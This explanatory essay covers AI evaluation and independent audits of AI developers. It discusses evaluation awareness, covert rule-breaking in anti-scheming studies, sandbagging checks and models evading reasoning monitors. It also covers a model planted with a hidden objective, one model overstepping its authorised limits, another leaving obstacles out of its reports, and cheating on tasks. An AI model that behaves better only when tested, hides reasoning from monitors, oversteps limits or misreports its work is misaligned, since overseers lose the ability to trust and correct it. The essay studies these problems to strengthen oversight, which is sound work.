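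LMArena did not adopt the proposal by Singh and colleagues to limit the number of private versions and publish all their scores. It argued that the public gains nothing from scores for models people cannot use. However, the scores would show how many attempts a developer had needed. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry wanted manufacturers to disclose every fire test for the same reason.

Even an honest comparison has to specify more than each model's name, because the scores may cover different tasks. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI put its new model 5.5 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work. OpenAI's score covered all 122 tasks, while Anthropic's covered 113 because the organisers had excluded nine on which a substitute model had stepped in. Those nine are 7 per cent of the battery, so including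 them could noticeably widen or narrow the lead. Excluding them is reasonable for measuring how good Fable 5.2 is, but less so for showing customers what happens when they give it a task.

### Recognising a test

Volkswagen's software recognised the laboratory test and then changed how the car ran. An AI model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*, and they have measured it in different ways to answer different questions.

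In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can recognise a test when asked to. They collected 1,000 conversations and task records, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 92 per cent for the human comparison group.

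A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. Anthropic therefore counted how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility unprompted. According to the system card of September 2025, it did so in about 13 per cent of the conversations in an automated safety test. This count misses conversations in which the model suspects a test but does not mention it, and includes remarks that do not affect its behaviour.

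Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of the runs in which it mentions a test and in 5 per cent of the others. Suspecting a test may have made it behave better, or the scenarios that looked artificial may have offered less temptation. To find out whether the suspicion matters, researchers have to vary it while keeping the rest of the test the same.

Two studies from 2025 avoided this problem. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al.) examined "covert actions", in which a model secretly breaks a rule or withholds information. Special training had reduced the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 from 13 to 0.4 per cent. The researchers then altered the model's written reasoning to make it more or less convinced that it was being tested. It took fewer covert actions when it believed it was being tested, and more when it did not. They concluded that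 some of the training's apparent success might be due to the model recognising the test. In the second study, Anthropic weakened the internal signals associated with test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and bad behaviour increased somewhat. Such changes may affect other parts of a model's thinking too, but both results suggest that a model can appear safer than it is when it recognises a test.

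Evaluators also worry that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills. METR's *June-August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning, which found many cases of cheating but indicated that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. OpenAI's answers to questions about how it trained the model made METR more confident in the result. METR warned that the approach would need considerable work as models improved.

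Newer models appear to recognise tests more often. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason a good deal about the test environment. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is right that a model's silence becomes weaker evidence as it gets better at hiding its reasoning. But his conclusion that later versions will always know they are being tested, without a change of course, goes further than the evidence, since "more signs" can mean a small increase from a moderate level.

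METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it, and would therefore probably notice something worse. METR might be more worried if a later model seemed much better behaved, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. This argument could become impossible to refute, with both good and bad behaviour counting as a warning. METR's solution is to look at how the developer obtained the improvement. If the developer had penalised the model for suspicious reasoning, the model might have learned to hide it, and its good behaviour in tests would mean little. Checking this takes much more access than evaluators usually get before a release.

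### Tests that changed a decision

Some safety tests still find faults that their subjects do not hide. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), reported that OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to release the model, so the test was clearly more than a formality.

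A failure like this is usually more informative than a pass. If models behave better when they suspect a test, one that oversteps its limits during a test would probably do so at least as often in use. A model might instead overstep more often in a test if it believes that nothing real is at stake, but a developer would be unwise to assume this and release the model.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to the system card, as quoted by thezvi, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of good behaviour but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Tests also showed that users could more easily talk it into answering dangerous requests, so OpenAI adjusted the model's refusals, which thezvi considers a partial remedy.

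Repairs of this kind make the next test harder to interpret. If a developer keeps retraining a model until it passes a particular test, the pass may mean that the problem is fixed or only that the model has learned that test. The developer can tell which by running a second set of tests that it did not use during the repair.

### Hidden tasks

Keeping tasks secret is the obvious way to stop models from memorising answers. It should also make developers work on a whole subject, as random checks do in Lazear's model. OpenAI recommends having experts write tasks privately and trained people grade the answers, and it uses this method in its own battery, GDPval.

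It matters who the tasks are hidden from. The successor, GDPval v2, is an internal OpenAI test, so rivals can't train on it but OpenAI could. An outside evaluator can keep the tasks from every developer until the first test, but the test itself usually requires sending them to a model on the developer's computers. The developer could promise not to keep the tasks, but the evaluator would have to trust that promise or replace the tasks after each use.

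Replacing test tasks is expensive. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two people do each task to measure how long it takes would require 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. As models improve, evaluators need longer tasks, which cost more.

Secrecy also makes mistakes in a test battery harder to find. Engineers could find the faults in SWE-bench Pro because they could inspect its public tasks and tests. A secret battery with 30 per cent broken tasks might produce precise-looking scores for years. Its owner could let a few independent engineers inspect a random sample of tasks in confidence, and could publish retired tasks so that everyone else can check them.

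A hidden test battery can help show whether a public one has leaked. If a model scores 80 per cent on public tasks and 60 per cent on equally hard hidden ones, the difference is probably due to familiarity with the public tasks. But hiding tests does not help them catch problems they do not check for, such as missing documentation in code.

### Realistic tests and monitoring in use

A test that looks like ordinary work is harder for a model to recognise as a test and covers more of what users need. METR's reviews of real programming tasks show this, but they also show that realism makes a test harder to control. In the 2025 study, some runs were useless because the model had found the human solution on the internet. Cutting off internet access would have prevented this, but it would also have made the test less like a programmer's normal work. Human review is also slow and noisy. Maintainers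 rejected about a third of the human code that had already been accepted.

Tests of dangerous behaviour cannot be fully realistic, because no evaluator should let a model damage a real bank as part of a test. Basing a test on records of real conversations makes it more convincing, but users may not have agreed to have their conversations used this way. Even a realistic test may become recognisable to the next model.

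A model can behave differently in tests than in real use, so developers and auditors also monitor it once it is in use. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, argue that many of the most important failures appear only after release, as users find new purposes for a system and change their behaviour in response to it. They propose continuously estimating the probability that a system is breaking a stated limit, instead of certifying it once.

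Monitoring real use is better than a test battery at finding rare faults. Suppose a model does something harmful once in 100,000 uses. A battery of 1,000 runs has only a 1 per cent chance of including a case, while a million real uses will include about ten. But if the monitor wrongly flags one harmless use in 1,000, those ten cases will be among about 1,000 false alarms. Monitoring also finds harm only after it has happened, and Vadlamani and colleagues note that developers then have to correct a system quickly, without time to retrain it completely.

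Somebody also has to define the limit. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that the software wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that a given score meant the same risk for both groups. Both used the same data but disagreed about what fairness required, and "safe" is a vaguer standard than either of their definitions of fairness.

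Monitoring after release also depends on records that the developer usually holds. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning will miss more as models get better at evading it, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in some tests. One that checks actions, such as which files a model opened, is harder to deceive, though an action can look innocent without the reasoning behind it. Evaluators could check a monitor by secretly inserting known violations and counting how many it catches, but this tests the monitor only on the kinds of violation they thought to insert.

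## Independent audits of AI developers

Tests of a model do not show whether its developer stores it securely, gives staff a version with fewer safeguards, or follows its own published safety rules. An auditor who examines the whole company can check all three. Models can also cause harm before release, because developers use their strongest models internally first. Bodkin and colleagues note that recent high-profile incidents involved models not yet available to the public.

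### What an audit of the company adds

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. Auditors would examine a developer's models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI systems and could gain business from such audits, but the argument for examining the whole company can be judged separately from their interests.

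Their main concern is that an auditor can be right about one part of a company and wrong about the company. This can happen in four ways:

- The auditor tests the main public model, while an internal team or a particular customer uses a riskier version.
- The developer relaxes a filter or adds a tool after the audit, so the audited set-up is no longer the one in use.
- Each part is safe alone but the combination is not. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help to carry it out when software links many of its actions together.
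- The public service is well protected, but a thief can copy the model from a poorly guarded internal server and run it without the safeguards.

Fire tests on cladding had similar problems with changed products and untested combinations.

Auditors would look at hardware because training a large model uses so much of it. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, and its records account for 90 per cent of their use over a month. The remaining 10 per cent is enough to keep 10,000 chips busy for the whole month. The developer may keep poor records, or it may have trained a model that it did not mention. An auditor who sees only the finished product would not know about the gap.

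### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit, so that readers of a report can tell how far to rely on it.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | For a few weeks, several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself | Deliberate concealment, undisclosed models, gaps between documents and practice, abilities that take great skill to bring out |
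| 2. Moderate | For months, some of the system's internal workings, samples of training records, full safety documents, past incidents, and staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Problems outside the samples, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | For years, every model in full, the training data, computing records and internal messages about safety, with authority to look into anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Collusion between several parties, tampering with the monitoring equipment or the hardware supply |
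| 4. Very high | Continuously, tamper-evident records from all hardware, plus sites and staff at short notice, using several independent teams | Almost nothing from the company | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

At level 1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That conclusion could be true even if the developer had supplied an unusually cautious version of the system. A level 2 auditor checks that the tested model is the one in use, and so would have noticed the special version of Llama 4 that Meta entered in Chatbot Arena. The auditor also repeats some of the developer's tests, and can find out whether the developer published only the favourable results.

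Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 audits for all developers of such systems, and level 2 audits soon for the most advanced developers. Neither level reliably detects fraud, so both could miss an AI developer that cheated as deliberately as Volkswagen did. They are better at finding carelessness, which also causes disasters, but someone has to follow up on the findings, which nobody did at Rana Plaza.

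The higher levels were not yet possible when the paper appeared in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if developers and funders invested heavily and soon. They suggested that verifying an AI safety agreement between the United States and China might eventually require level 4, because each side would expect the other to cheat if it could.

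### Searching for a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested how much auditors' access matters by deliberately giving a language model a defect and asking four teams to find it. Developers often train a model using a second one, called a reward model, which scores its answers. The researchers trained their model to produce whatever it had learned that reward models wrongly favour, even if users would not want it. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where chocolate did not belong.

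Three teams could examine the model's internals and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. That team had roughly the access of a level 1 auditor, although level 1 also includes several versions of the model and some internal documents.

The result supports deeper access, but only one team worked without it, and that team may have been less skilled or less lucky. The other three teams had access to both the model's internal workings and its training data, so the experiment does not show which helped more. The training data included documents describing the supposed flaws of reward models, so a team could find strong clues by searching it without understanding anything about the model's internal workings. Knowing which kind of access helped more would be useful to a developer that wanted to save money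 on audits.

A planted defect has other limits as a test of auditors. Participants have good reason to expect a defect, so they keep looking, whereas an auditor of a real model has to decide when to stop and report that nothing is wrong. A defect that arises by accident may also leave no telltale documents in the training data. Because the researchers tested teams on a single altered model, they could not measure how often a team would raise a false alarm about a sound one. A more realistic exercise would give each team ten models without saying how many had been altered.

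### The laws of 2026

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California passed two laws about auditors in September. The table draws on the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the text of the first of the California laws in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and the official summary of the second in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

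| Law | What it requires | Who may audit | How often | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | An audit of compliance with the Act's safety rules and of internal controls | A competent third party; neither side may have a financial interest in the other | Yearly, from 2028 | The developer, but never according to the result |
| California SB 813 | No audit; the state designates expert auditors that developers may choose to use | Any auditor may apply for designation | No set schedule | The developer may pay a market rate, but never according to the result |
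| California AB 1405 | Registration of anyone who sells or conducts a covered AI audit | Only registered auditors, from 2029 | No set schedule for audits | Auditors pay a yearly registration fee |

The Illinois audit applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must publish a "framework" explaining how it identifies dangerous abilities, reduces the risks, protects unreleased models from theft and manages its internal use of them. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describes any material departures. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

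The weakness is that the developer writes the framework. Illinois lists the subjects the framework must cover but does not say how safe a model has to be. A developer that promises to "consider" outside testing can pass more easily than one that promises a particular test before every release. The forensic laboratories that never set an acceptable error rate had the same advantage. Yearly audits could therefore encourage vague promises. Illinois does require a developer to publish any material change to its framework and give a reason, which would at least make any weakening of the promises obvious.

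The framework also covers only catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A developer could pass the audit with a model that encourages some users to harm themselves. Brundage and colleagues would include that harm in an audit.

The developer chooses the auditor and can choose another the next year, which puts pressure on the auditor to please it. The trial in Gujarat suggests that banning payment by result does not remove this pressure. Under Brundage and colleagues' definitions, an auditor paid by the developer cannot reach level 3, however much access the law provides. California also has rules on auditor independence, but they became weaker as AB 1405 went through the legislature. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a developer for 12 months after auditing it,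 but the final version only bars them from seeking one during the audit.

In a California Senate press release, the office of SB 813's author calls the law's framework voluntary. A developer still has some reason to use a designated auditor, because a court may consider the audit if somebody sues over harm caused by the system, though the audit does not settle the case. The state must also announce that publishing its criteria is not an endorsement of any AI system. This is a sensible precaution, since buyers and workers have read too much into factory certificates.

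The European Union relies more on its regulator. Under its AI Act, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, request access to a model and its source code, and evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission chooses the experts, which avoids the main conflict of interest in Illinois. But the Act sets no schedule for these evaluations, so a provider that gives the Commission no cause for concern could go for years without one.

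Developers have also made voluntary promises. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to hosting outside evaluators inside the companies. Later that month, President Trump and six technology companies signed a legally unenforceable accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. An evaluator who works in the building can notice changes that a yearly visitor would miss, but may also become too familiar with the company, as returning restaurant inspectors in Florida apparently did with restaurants. Bodkin and colleagues recommend rotating AI auditors between teams for a similar reason.

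### Secrecy and cost

Developers have good reasons to worry about giving auditors access. Anyone with enough computers can run a copied model, and Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen. An auditor who works for several developers could also pass ideas from one to another, even without meaning to.

Auditors can reduce the risk of leaking a developer's secrets by working on the developer's premises or on computers that the developer monitors. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that hides each side's secrets from the other during a test, though only with small models not in commercial use. Such a system would also protect the audit, since a developer that cannot see the test questions cannot train a model on them.

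Some precautions that protect a developer's confidential information make an audit worse. Illinois allows a developer to restrict note-taking and forbid auditors to remove or keep documents. An auditor without notes will find it hard to defend an unfavourable conclusion, and nobody else can check how the auditor reached it. The developer could instead keep the auditor's notes in a sealed file on its own premises, for a regulator to open if there is a dispute. Illinois also lets the developer redact the audit report to protect trade secrets or security, and gives state officials a right only to the redacted version. Officials may then have to trust that the developer did not use the redactions to hide a failure.

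Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. For the smallest developer that Illinois covers, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. That seems affordable, but the figure excludes the time engineers spend answering questions and any delay to a release. Developers would also pay more if each state wanted a separate audit. Under SB 813, California officials must accept reports prepared for similar requirements where practicable, and Illinois would let developers follow an equivalent federal rule.

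### Asking people to explain their work

Bodkin and colleagues propose auditing what a developer's staff understand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. If the people who approve that code do not understand it, their approval means little, even if every form is correctly signed.

In a *comprehension audit*, independent auditors choose a piece of research or engineering and question the people responsible. They choose some pieces because they look risky or important, and others at random so that the results can reveal a trend. They study the work without telling the team, then call a meeting on short notice so the team has little time to cram. If the meeting does not happen in time, the work is put on hold.

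The meeting resembles an oral examination and might last up to 90 minutes. Staff may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. For every important aspect, at least one person has to explain what the team did and why. Nobody has to explain exactly why a model behaves as it does, because no one in the industry can yet do that reliably. If the team fails, the developer must pause every release that depends on the work until the team has closed the gap. A department that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything. No individual should be penalised at work for a poor answer.

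Random selection may not give a team much reason to prepare in advance. Suppose a developer completes 200 projects a quarter and auditors examine 17 of them at random, so each has an 8.5 per cent chance of selection. If understanding a project takes three extra days, a team that cares only about time will spend them in advance only if failing an audit would delay it by more than about 35 days (3 ÷ 0.085). If failing only meant having to do the three days' study then, the team would wait. The audit scheme therefore needs its heavier penalties for repeated failure in order to change behaviour. However, Bodkin and colleagues regard better preparation as a secondary benefit. They mainly want to detect a widespread loss of understanding, for which 17 random audits can be enough.

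A department could also appoint one person to learn each project well enough to answer questions. This would be a partial success, since somebody would understand the work. It would be gaming if that person learned the answers only after the team had approved the code, and auditors are supposed to look for records from the time of the decision. The proposal's evidence does not test any of this. It shows that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code has grown and people write fewer review comments per line. This may mean that people understand the code less, or that the code is simpler.

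### Published criteria and hidden checks

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature". According to Citizen Portal, the Chamber's representative told legislators that AI auditing had no objective standards, and that registering auditors without clear standards would lead to audits of uneven quality. A supporter of the bill compared AI audits to the audited accounts that businesses already rely on. This comparison partly supports the Chamber's objection, because accountants follow detailed published standards.

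The Chamber's objection has some merit. A developer cannot plan for a requirement it has not seen, and penalising it for breaking a secret rule is unfair. Without common criteria, two auditors may reach opposite conclusions about the same company, and a developer can hire the more lenient one. Auditors of hiring software in New York could not agree on how to calculate one ratio. Publishing the criteria also lets outsiders find mistakes in them, as happened with SWE-bench Pro.

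The argument against publishing audit criteria is that developers will work on whatever the criteria mention. Unlike a factory, an AI developer can train its product directly on a published test, so its test results may improve within days while the danger stays the same. Brundage and colleagues therefore want criteria to be protected against gaming and auditors to be free to choose their own measures. Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated invented firms in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* and found that random audit dates helped when the firms did not know them in advance.

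An auditor can resolve much of the disagreement by publishing the rule and keeping the particular check secret. A rule could say that a model must refuse at least 99 per cent of requests for help with making a nerve agent. The developer would know this threshold but not which 1,000 requests the auditor would use. SB 813 allows this approach. California must publish its criteria for designating auditors, while each applicant proposes its own tests and must give the state and legislature only an annual summary of its methods.

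Keeping test requests hidden makes it harder for a developer to appeal a failed audit. The developer should be able to see the requests its model was marked down for, since some of them may have been harmless. The auditor would then have to replace those requests, unless an independent reviewer trusted by both sides examined them in confidence instead of the developer.

A hazard that nobody has thought of is harder to deal with, because neither a published list nor a secret one would include it. A general duty to manage serious risks would cover it, but a developer could reasonably argue that it had no warning of what the duty meant. Alternatively, the auditor could be free to investigate anything and report its findings, while the regulator penalizes only breaches of published rules. A developer would then have no legal reason to fix a newly discovered hazard until the regulator added it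 to the rules, though customers and insurers who read the report might act sooner.
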